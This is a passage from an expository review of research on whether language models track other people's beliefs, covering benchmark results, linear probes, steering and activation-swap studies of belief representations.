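Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured the gap in predictions using 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each model answers separate two-choice questions about whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. The table shows results for some of the 21 models without any special prompting.

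| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The researchers added GPT-5 in a later version. It can reason at length before answering, yet it was worse than the older o1-preview at predicting behavior like Mary's. Much more capable models have followed GPT-5, so its scores don't establish the current limit.

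The scores below 50% are worse than guessing, so these models were making a systematic mistake. They often answered as if the character knew what the reader knows. In one story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even after reasoning step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning covered what he would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but not whether he could know.

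Gu and colleagues then included each model's own answer about awareness in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting behavior rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. The models could evidently use information about awareness when the prompt included it, but often did not use it otherwise.

The first column may exaggerate the models' ability. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% while a version three times its size scored 62.1%, which looks more like a bias toward "no" than an understanding of the character's beliefs. Strachan and colleagues suspected a similar bias when Llama 2 outperformed people at detecting faux pas, remarks whose speakers don't realize they will offend. Its advantage disappeared when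 they varied how likely the speaker was to know. The low scores in the last column may also partly reflect a bias against answering "reasonable", which is always correct there.

Answers to the behavior question also depend on what a model has learned about stories. A writer who mentions mold in the first sentence usually intends it to matter, so the model might predict that Mary will discover it. It could therefore be good at predicting the text even while mispredicting what someone in Mary's position would do.

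The size of the gap also varies between tests. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on several sets of questions. On the SimpleToM stories, accuracy was 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the other two kinds of question than on questions about awareness. On OpenToM, which has longer stories, the difference was at most 8.5 points, and for one model it was slightly reversed. But the easier OpenToM questions concern characters' attitudes, so the two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing.

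Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behavior from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding brief training on an answered question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model answered examples in the prompt instead of this training gave 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behavior was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues caution that such improvements don't prove the model already had the required knowledge.

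### What a score can rule out

Behavioral tests are good at ruling out particular shortcuts, such as always naming the original place or always going by the facts. Neither rule explains GPT-4's errors, because it attributed a false belief to someone looking into a transparent container but often predicted that people in everyday stories would act on facts they couldn't know. It may depart from the facts only when a story resembles the classic tests, although its better results with Pi and colleagues' added sentences show that resemblance isn't the only factor.

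No finite set of stories eliminates every shortcut, and publishing a test makes it less useful, because later models may train on it. Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of alterations partly for this reason. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend following researchers on animal minds, who test one alternative explanation after another, including learned associations, and build a case from many kinds of evidence.

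Ullman's rule that failures outweigh successes also has problems. It would suggest that the four-year-olds who couldn't predict where the fish would go had no idea of Sally's belief, although they had just stated it. He would presumably answer that children and language models should be judged differently. Children learn from far less text, and we have independent reasons to think their minds work like ours, so a score that is good evidence about a child can be weak evidence about a model. Ullman uses this distinction to escape Kosinski's dilemma, and he holds that it would still apply if a future model passed every altered story.

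Researchers can use stories to test most of the criteria for a belief-like variable. They can give characters different information, have someone phone them with news, change their goals, or ask both what they will say and where they will go. However, the answers don't directly show whether the network uses one variable for all of them. A model could score perfectly by using a separate method for each kind of question, or fail because it tracks a character's belief accurately but doesn't use it to predict where the character will go. Identifying either case requires looking at the model's activations.

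## Reading attributed beliefs from language-model activations

The simplest way to look for an attributed belief in a model's activations is to train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The two main studies of this kind use BigToM, a set of stories that Gandhi and colleagues generated from 200 templates in 2023. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Researchers follow each version with a statement about what is in the pitcher, run the text through the model and record the activations at the last word. The probe uses only these activations to predict whether Noor believes the statement.

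### How a linear probe works

Suppose a network has only two activations. The first, x₁, is 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't. The second, x₂, is 1 if the statement says "almond milk" and −1 if it says "oat milk".

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | x₁ | x₂ | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | 1 | −1 | No | No |
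| No | Almond milk | −1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | −1 | −1 | No | Yes |

The probe turns the activations into a probability that the answer is yes:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b to lower the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). When all three are 0, the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 50% on every row, and the average is 0.69. A large w₂ is enough for the probe to learn whether the statement is true. If w₂ is 4 and the other two are 0, the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 98% on every row, and the average falls to 0.02.

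No choice of weights works for what Noor believes. The sum inside the formula would have to be positive on the first and last rows and negative on the two middle rows. Each pair of sums adds up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative. A linear rule can therefore get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. But if the network had a third activation that was 1 when the statement matched what Noor thinks and −1 otherwise, a linear probe could read that activation. A linear probe that succeeds on Noor's beliefs is therefore a sign that the network has already combined what she saw with what the statement says.

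A probe's success at reading Noor's belief from a network's activations does not prove that the network encodes the belief for a reason. A network with thousands of activations mixes its inputs in so many ways that a probe might also read useless combinations, such as whether exactly one of the statements "Noor saw the swap" and "the coworker is a man" is true. If a probe could read that combination equally well, its success at reading her belief would be much weaker evidence.

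Probes need other controls because they have so many weights. The largest model in these studies, Llama-2-70B, has 8,192 activations at each position in its residual stream, so a probe can fit almost any labels for a few hundred examples. Researchers test the probe on held-out examples, preferably from new story templates. They also retrain it on shuffled labels to check that its score falls to chance.

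Another worry is that the probe works out the answer from the story itself, rather than finding an answer the model has worked out. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), which uses probes to predict whether a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed, compares them with BERT, an older language model that sees only the text. If BERT could predict success equally well, cues in the text would be enough. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), which probes for the final state of objects in short texts, compares its probe with a rule that assumes nothing changes, and also applies the probe to altered versions of the model. Finally, researchers can change the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as adding a few random words. If the probe then fails, it was probably not simply detecting what Noor thinks.

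### What Noor thinks and what is in the pitcher

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained a separate probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. One set of probes was trained to predict whether a character named Noor believed a given statement, and another to predict whether an all-knowing observer would believe it.

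Probes for the all-knowing view were accurate on many heads, across all but the first layers. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers scored above 80%. Mistral has 1,024 heads, so a few probes would score well by luck, but if each validation set had 200 examples, the best of 1,024 probes that were only guessing would reach about 61%. A score above 80% also exceeds the 75% that a linear rule could reach if the network only stored the two facts in the table separately. On some heads, a single probe could also sort the examples into the table's four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

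Zhu and colleagues interpret the all-knowing view as the model's own belief, distinct from the one it attributes to Noor. But this view may be easy to decode because of how often the story mentions each milk. The Noor story mentions oat milk three times and almond milk once, and the swap always happens, so a probe could do well by treating the less-mentioned milk as the real one. Adding stories in which nobody touches the pitcher would help to rule this out.

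### Steering the heads

A probe's weights also define a direction in the activations, and researchers can shift activations along it while the model answers a question. Zhu and colleagues did this with the heads whose probes were most accurate. The table shows the percentage of questions about characters' beliefs that Mistral answered correctly, and the percentage of stories for which it answered both versions correctly.

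| Direction of the push | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "she believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "she believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Pushes in random directions made almost no difference, so the last two results depend on something specific to those directions. The push towards what the character believes also had no effect, which is hard to explain if that direction represents her belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may have masked its effect.

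The most effective push was the same in every story, whether or not the character saw the change, so it could not by itself supply information about what she knew. Mistral started with a strong bias towards the facts. Pushing it towards outdated answers would correct that bias, and would raise the percentage of stories with both versions right if another part of the model already distinguished the versions. The other model tested, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, fits this explanation even better. The same kind of push raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% and lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%, while the percentage with both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%.

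Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the direction was specific to one kind of question. They identified it using questions that ask what a character believes, given what she saw, then applied it to questions about what she will do. On these, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% when the character's belief was false. On questions that give her action and ask what she must have believed, accuracy rose from 22% to 38% when her belief was false but fell from 91% to 73% when it was true. A belief-like variable should serve several kinds of prediction. These results are weak evidence of one, because a direction that generally pushed answers away from the facts would also carry over to other kinds of question.

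### Larger models, further training and altered prompts

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) extended this to six versions of Llama-2 and six of Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It probed the residual stream instead of single attention heads.

Probes for the all-knowing view reached 95% accuracy on even the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and in most models this view was readable from the first layers. Characters' beliefs became readable only in the middle layers, and only in some models. Probes for these beliefs reached around 80% on Llama-2-13B but about 60% on Pythia-12B, possibly because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Beliefs could appear in later layers than reality even if the model has no special mechanism for minds, because working out what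 Noor thinks takes an extra step. The probe's high accuracy on reality in such a small model strengthens the suspicion that word counts or something similar are enough to predict that label.

Further training to follow instructions also raised the best probe's accuracy, by 20 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, 11 in the 13-billion version and 5 in the 70-billion version. Trott and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect of such training on how models completed false-belief stories. The two results are compatible, because this training could change when a model computes what Noor thinks without improving its ability to do so. Continuing a text rarely requires assessing a bare statement at the end of a story, but a model that has learned to answer questions might do so routinely.

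Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompts. Probe accuracy for characters' beliefs generally fell when they put ten random tokens before the statement or added a second statement from an unrelated story. It also generally fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which they had expected to help. It rose when the story stated the character's initial belief. Accuracy for the all-knowing view stayed high and hardly changed across the prompts, and was still about 95% with the unrelated statement. The contrast between the two views is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret, because a probe for the all-knowing view could rely on how often the story mentions each kind of milk, and ten random tokens would not change that count.

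The researchers argue that their probes found structured representations rather than spurious correlations, partly because probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance. This is weak evidence because shuffled labels on new examples are random, so any probe should score about 50% on them, including one that relies on a spurious correlate in the real data. A second control is more informative. Probes kept most of their accuracy when the researchers gave them only the few directions along which the activations varied most, so the result did not depend on having thousands of weights. But a spurious correlate could also vary along those directions.

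In the early layers, probes for characters' beliefs did worse than chance, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. This could happen if one version of a story was in the training data and another was in the test data. A probe that had memorized that a character believes a statement would give the same answer for the test version, where the character does not believe it. Bortoletto and colleagues noticed the same problem when they reproduced Zhu and colleagues' results, and report that the earlier code raised every score below 50% to 50%.

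They also steered the models with a simpler method. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect completions of the same stories, then added this average to its activations while it answered. With Llama-2-13B-chat, the percentage of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. Accuracy increased on both true and false beliefs, so a push towards outdated answers can't explain the gain. The same addition raised the corresponding score from 38% to 54% on questions about actions, and from 31% to 87% on inferring beliefs from actions.

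Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that the added direction corresponds to taking another agent's perspective, but one of their own checks makes this doubtful. They replaced the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, so that nobody had a false belief, and adding the direction still improved every model's answers. The direction may therefore help models choose correct answers in general. Some gains could also occur without understanding. Without steering, the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored exactly 44% on both versions of all three tasks, as it would if it always picked the same option. Zhu and colleagues' method of steering raised this to 54% on both versions of two tasks, but the model may just have switched to the other option.

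### Videos, games and the person typing

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that take video as well as text. It introduced GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions, in which two agents move between three rooms. An agent that closes a door perceives nothing beyond it, so something nearby can be hidden from it. This matters because in ToMnet's mazes a network could predict many moves correctly by learning that distant objects don't affect an agent's next move.

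Probes on the attention heads of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-Next-Video could read characters' beliefs from the middle layers through the last, but not from the first layers. Li and colleagues also ran the probes on a second model and a set of more realistic videos, and report that steering along the probes' directions improved the models' answers.

The labels make the probes' success hard to interpret. An example counted as correct only if it had both the right perspective and the right conclusion about the belief, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting a mismatch between the video and the text. The researchers also had only 148 samples, 37 of which they used for validation. If each sample supplied one example and a thousand heads were scored on random guesses, the best would get about 28 right, or 75%. A cluster of heads with high scores in neighboring layers would be better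 evidence than any single high score.

All these studies concern characters in a story or game. For a chatbot, the most important beliefs may be those of the person typing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) mentions whether a model represents its users' states as a question for researchers to investigate. This is harder to study because no narrator reports what the user has seen. Suppose someone asks for the opening hours of a shop that has closed down. She probably thinks it is still in business, but a probe trained on such questions might detect only that the model has information about the closure. A better test would use the same question after different conversations, including one in which the user has already mentioned the closure and wants the old hours for an article.

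### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe may detect a correlate of belief rather than belief itself. If researchers paired every story with "the pitcher contains almond milk", a probe could succeed by detecting whether Noor was watching. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by pairing each version of the story with both statements, so whether she was watching does not by itself predict whether she believes the statement. The probe could still be detecting a representation of the last milk she *saw* in the pitcher, which always matches her belief in these stories. Researchers could separate the two with stories in which the coworker tells her about the swap afterwards.

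Zhu and colleagues traced which words most affected activations along their directions. These included the words describing what the character wanted and first did, the change itself, and whether she perceived it. This is some evidence that the directions track beliefs, but a record of the last thing she saw would depend on the same words. The direction that steered Mistral best is also ambiguous. It points towards cases in which the character believes something false, which in these stories happens only when she misses the change. Steering along it could make the model answer as if she hadn't been looking, while the rest of the model computes what she would then think.

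Philosophers distinguish the part of a system that does the representing from what that part represents. Williams and colleagues explain that identifying the part still leaves open why it should stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. A probe finds a candidate for that part but provides only suggestive evidence of what it represents, because the researcher chose the labels.

The other reason for caution is that a model may not use the information a probe reads from it. Mistral averaged 64% on questions about characters' true and false beliefs, and only 33% on the false-belief questions, although probes on some of its heads identified both kinds of belief more than 80% of the time. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes a similar discrepancy for the state of objects. Probes had some success in reading that state from language models, but the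 models' predictions suggested that the models either did not capture it or did not use it.

### Standards for a belief that belongs to someone else

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) for a model's own beliefs. They look inside models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on them. Researchers can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by letting her choose which to bet a dollar on, but a language model can't receive the dollar. This is less of a problem for the beliefs a model attributes to real people, because researchers can offer the person the bet and check whether the model's representation of her belief matches her choice.

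When a model attributes a belief to someone else, the attribution is accurate if it matches what that person believes. The labels for Noor's beliefs already apply this test, because the story's author decides what she thinks.

The coherence standard applies only partly to attributed beliefs. If a model represents Noor as thinking that the pitcher holds only oat milk, it should not also represent her as thinking that it holds only almond milk. A researcher could test this by checking that a probe's probabilities for the two statements add up to about 1. But the standard applies to each person separately, since the model can represent the pitcher as holding almond milk and Noor as thinking it holds oat milk without contradiction. The standard also has to be looser than it would be for an ideal reasoner. Stich's safety engineer did not believe everything that followed from his data, so a model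 that attributed all of it to him would be wrong.

The uniformity requirement applies fully to attributed beliefs and probably needs extending. Herrmann and Levinstein want one representation to work across subject matters, so a probe trained on milk should also work on marbles. For attributed beliefs, it should work across people as well. The coworker in Noor's story knows about the swap, so the same method ought to show that he thinks the pitcher holds almond milk while Noor thinks it holds oat milk. Zhu and colleagues' probes decode only the main character's belief, and might be tracking the view of whoever is uninformed. The drop in accuracy after ten random tokens also counts against uniformity.

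The use criterion applies to language models unchanged. Steering shows that the directions affect answers, but it adds the same vector to the activations for every story, so it can't show that the model uses those directions to work out what Noor thinks. A stricter test would take the activations that supposedly carry her belief in one story, put them into another, and check that only the predictions about her change. This is closer to the approach of circuit-level studies such as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026).

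## Interventions on how language models separate belief from reality

A swap experiment is a stricter test than steering. Researchers run a model on two stories, copy some activations from one run into the same place in the other, and let the altered run finish. If the activations carry the information the hypothesis claims, the model's answer should change to the one the researchers predicted.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B by swapping activations between stories. In one story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. When the prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the jar with some other drink. The researchers copied the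 activations at the last position of the prompt from the second story into the first. The model's answer after the swap depends on what information those activations carry.

| What the copied activations carry | Answer to the first story |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |
| The word "tea" | Tea |
| "The first drink in the story" | Beer |

When the researchers copied the activations at a layer between 34 and 52 of Llama-3-70B's 80 layers, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong in the first story and doesn't occur in the second. When they copied them after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases tested. The "beer" answers show that for many layers the model represents the answer by its place in the story, and only later retrieves the word.

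### Looking back for Carla's drink

Prakash and colleagues explain this with a procedure that has four steps. The layer numbers are for Llama-3-70B.

1. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the jar and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second. The characters' and containers' labels are at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the position of each drink also holds the labels of the character and container that go with it. "Coffee" therefore carries the labels of Carla and the cup as well as its own.
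3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their labels reach the last position by layer 34. Attention heads match them with the labels stored at "coffee" and bring back that drink's label, "second". This is the binding lookback.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the label "second" to find the second drink and brings back the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

In a lookback, a model stores one copy of a label with a piece of information and another copy elsewhere, then retrieves the information by matching the two. The researchers suggest that training favors this mechanism because a model processes a story before the question appears. The model can store labels using few resources and retrieve the details later.

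To test the second step, the researchers reversed the two sentences of the story, so that Carla came first, and copied each drink's activations from the reversed story to the same drink in the original. The original story's wording stayed the same, but "beer" now carried the labels of the second character and container. In layers 33 to 38, this changed the model's answer about Carla's cup from "coffee" to "beer".

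Another test changed the labels of the characters and containers. Under the researchers' account, this change alone should have no effect, because the question and the drinks would both receive the new labels and still match. The answer switched to the other drink only when the researchers also held the drinks' activations fixed. The account is more convincing because it correctly predicted when the change would have no effect, not only when the answer would switch.

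The third lookback concerns what characters can see. In the basic stories, neither character sees what the other does, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no way of knowing. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the right answer to what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers copied activations from a story in which he can see her into one in which he can't. The model's answer changed in the same way when they copied activations from the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23, or from the question and answer positions after layer 31. In the layers between, neither copy worked alone, but both together did. This pattern is expected if the sentence and the question each hold a copy of the same label, since replacing only one leaves the two mismatched. The evidence is consistent with this lookback retrieving the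 observed character's order label, but stories with only two characters can't settle what it retrieves.

The mechanism is specific to a character and responds to what that character could see, so it meets two of the criteria for a belief-like variable. But in these stories, each character fills a different container and nobody changes the contents afterwards. A character is either right about what a container holds or doesn't know, so the model never has to attribute a false belief. "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" also has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalizes to BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor's oat milk, in which characters can be wrong. However, they chose only examples that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism explains the model's successes but not its frequent failures on other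 false-belief tests.

### A slot for the color and a switch for the question

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a preprint from July 2026, uses stories in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is really red. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The researchers varied the order of the two statements so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last color it had read. On a related task, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. Three 7-billion-parameter models did well in either order, so the researchers studied the activations of models at least that large, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

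Instead of copying all the activations at a position, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions that are enough to change the answer. If *h* is the list of activations in one run and *h*_donor is the list from the other, the swap produces

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_donor − h)

Each column of the matrix R is one of the directions. Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the runs that lies along them. Suppose two activations have values (1, 3) in the first run and (5, 3) in the donor, and a single direction weights them equally. The swap gives (3, 5), which has the donor's sum, 8, but keeps the first run's difference between the two activations. Training adjusts R until the swap changes the answer as intended, while the model stays fixed.

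The researchers first compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer. For example, if Anna paints the cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, Carol should think the cup is blue. Directions trained to control stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa. The researchers measured this as transfer, the share of the directions' control over their own question that carries over to another question. A score of 0 means the directions did no better than random ones. In models without instruction training, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. The two sets of eight directions had only about three dimensions in common, so they overlapped only partly. In an instruction-trained Qwen model, transfer fell to 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs but was 0.89 from inferred to stated.

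Inferred and stated beliefs responded differently to changes in the text. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer about her belief changed to match in 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about visibility to a stated belief left the answer unchanged in all cases on Qwen and 95% on Mistral. When someone repainted an object after the text had stated a character's belief about its color, GPT-4o mini gave the new color 91% of the time if she saw the repainting and kept the stated color 84% of the time if she didn't. The researchers suggest that the visibility lookback delivers inferred beliefs to the same place where stated beliefs enter directly.

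They call this place the slot, and it isn't specific to belief. Directions trained to change what Anna thinks changed the answer about the cup's real color almost as strongly, with transfer of 89% to 95% in most comparisons and 85% in one direction on OLMo-2. Stories about materials instead of colors gave similar results. So the slot contains "blue" or "red", but the directions that control it don't determine whether that is the color Anna believes the cup to be or its real color.

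The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the color word, and it distinguished belief statements from statements about reality perfectly in layers 1 to 28. The information was present at that position but not in the directions that controlled the answer, so the probe's accuracy did not show that the model used that information to answer.

The choice between belief and reality occurs at the end of the question, in directions that the researchers call a router. To test whether these directions select belief or store a color, they took activations from a text about a different object and color, such as one in which Ben believes a bowl is green. They copied a few directions from these activations into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real color. The answer would be "green" if the copied directions carried a color, and "blue", the color Anna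 believes the cup to be, if they selected belief. It was "blue" every time, and another set of directions made models answer questions about belief with the real color just as reliably. Each set had little effect when used for the opposite switch, recovering at most 20% of the effect in the main tests and 28% in additional ones.

They also removed the router's directions during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router's directions lowered accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router's directions lowered accuracy on reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions made almost no difference. One secondary check failed on Qwen, where the copied activations seem to have been slightly unlike any that the model normally produces. The removal test doesn't use copied activations, so this problem doesn't affect it.

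### Paintings, yesterday and what might have been

A sentence can describe something other than present reality. For example, a flower that is red in the garden can be purple in a painting and white in someone's memory. Formal semanticists treat these cases separately because they follow different logical rules, while Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces treats them as products of one operation. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion to the belief preprint, tests which account better describes language models.

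Researchers trained directions to switch a model's answer in one kind of context, such as "if things were different", then used the same directions in the other contexts, which included beliefs, paintings, possibilities and the past. Random directions changed roughly a third of the answers, so the transfer score corrects for this. If trained directions change 83% of answers in a new context and random ones change 35%, transfer is (0.83 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 0.74. Transfer averaged 0.73 on Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 on Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 on Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as one shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon barely passed, and some of their individual runs fell below 0.7. Directions trained on the past also worked well for the future, which was not in the original set of contexts.

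Probes covered nine contexts, including dreams and films. Some similar contexts, such as past and yesterday, grouped into families, but belief was not specially separated from the other contexts. A probe trained on belief transferred to hypothetical cases at least as well as probes typically transferred between families. Directions trained on paintings transferred to other contexts less well than the rest did.

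This would make belief one use of a general mechanism, but the evidence comes from three small models, each with about 3 billion parameters. The belief preprint found that models of this size, including Qwen2.5-3B, could not reliably infer what a character thinks from what she sees. The shared-router tests used only beliefs stated in the text, such as "Alice believes the flower is green". The results therefore show that small models retrieve a stated belief in much the same way as they retrieve the contents of a painting, but not that larger models infer beliefs with a mechanism they also use for paintings.

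The sharing may also be less complete than it looks, because directions that move an answer away from reality could work for both beliefs and paintings without distinguishing between them. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two such contexts can be separated in general, but they found separate routers when they tested larger models on sentences that combine contexts. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" and "Alice believes the cup is red" shared the slot, with transfer of at least 0.90, but the router for her past belief had no effect on answers about her present one. The same pattern held for paintings of photographs and for paintings described inside beliefs. A model may use one kind of router for many contexts but form a distinct one when a task requires distinguishing two of them.

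### Belief heads and an AI researcher

Removing part of a model is a cruder intervention than a swap, but it can reveal which parts the model depends on. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes an AI research system that proposes and tests hypotheses about language models. People set the topic, and agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 did the research. One of the system's studies, from August 2026, claims to find attention heads for belief.

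The prompts state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then ask either where James thinks it is or where it really is (New Jersey). The study calls the second kind of question "personal belief", although it tests whether the model can still give the right fact after reading a false belief. In Pythia-1B, switching off one head in an early layer reduced accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34% and accuracy on the factual question from 78% to 71%. Switching off three later heads reduced accuracy on the factual question from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. Switching off random heads changed little.

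A simpler explanation fits these numbers just as well. Los Angeles is the only city in the prompt, so a model can answer the question about James by copying it and the factual question by recalling New Jersey. The early head might copy recent text, and the later heads might favor stored facts. Without the later heads, the model usually answered both questions with the city in the prompt. Steele and colleagues ruled out this explanation by putting both colors in the text, but the Mechanist prompts include only one of the two places.

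The system also used a probe to classify each question, then amplified the heads that were supposed to help. Overall accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B and 15.3 in Pythia-410M, much more than when the prompt included a hint about which answer to give. But by its own criteria, the system had found no clear belief heads in Pythia-410M. Amplifying a component can evidently improve answers even when that component isn't the normal mechanism. In several larger models, correcting for James's false belief depended on many heads instead of three.

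Three human experts gave the system 83% for experimental design when it tried to reproduce 16 published results. It scored higher than the other AI systems they assessed, but 83% is still a reason to seek an independent replication of the belief study, which was not one of the 16 results.

### Steering a negotiator

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, used swaps to improve how a model behaves in conversation. They ran one copy of a model on a negotiation in which two people divide food, water and firewood. They then inserted the activations from one layer into a second copy and asked it what each person wanted, intended and believed. With Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the answers were most accurate when the activations came from the earliest layers. The researchers conclude that models encode mental states mainly in those layers.

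That conclusion conflicts with the finding that probes could read characters' beliefs only from the middle layers, and the method probably explains the conflict. Activations from the first layers still contain most of the conversation, so the second copy can work out the answer itself. Even activations from layer 0, where the model has done very little processing, gave results close to those of the model reading the conversation normally. Good answers from early activations therefore don't necessarily show that the first copy had already inferred anyone's beliefs. Accuracy about beliefs was also low in the negotiations, never exceeding 29% for either person at any layer, although it reached about 80% for one party in a set of persuasive conversations.

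The steering itself worked better. Li, Shi and Deng trained small additions to the early layers so that the second copy would answer questions about mental states correctly, then had it write the next line of the conversation. Human judges scored the lines from 0 to 1 for how well they reflected the other person's mind. The average for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.165 to 0.485, compared with 0.360 for a rival method that involved first writing out the other person's mental state. This shows that better internal information about people can change a model's output. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the training also used labels for desires and intentions, and the improvement could have come entirely from information about who wanted the firewood. The result also doesn't show what the model did before the researchers changed it.

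### Can a swap find something that isn't there?

A flexible enough search for a procedure inside a network may impose the procedure instead of discovering it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any procedure for the same task if they allow arbitrarily complicated translations between the network's activations and the procedure's variables. One assumption is that the activations never lose information about the input. A complicated translation can then recover the whole input from the activations, calculate what the chosen procedure would do next, and pick activations that produce that answer. A match may therefore reflect computation done by the translation rather than by the network.

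Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to predict "Juana". With a complicated translation, swaps matched a sensible procedure for this task in 100% of cases, even in language models with random weights that could not do the task. The same method could presumably appear to find Sally's false belief in an untrained network.

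The belief preprint answers the objection directly. Its researchers allowed only linear directions, as in the formula above, and compared every effect with that of random directions. They also relied on effects that training did not reward. For example, the directions trained on Anna's belief also controlled the cup's real color. The removal test also showed that the router's directions were necessary in ordinary runs.

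This is a good reply, and Sutter and colleagues' results support part of it, because linear translations came close to a perfect match only after a network had finished training. The random comparison is also necessary. In the companion preprint, swapping along a single random direction changed 58% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the same share as a direction the researchers constructed by hand. Only trained directions changed more. The objection applies less to Prakash and colleagues' main results, because copying every activation at a position made the model say "beer" without any fitted translation.

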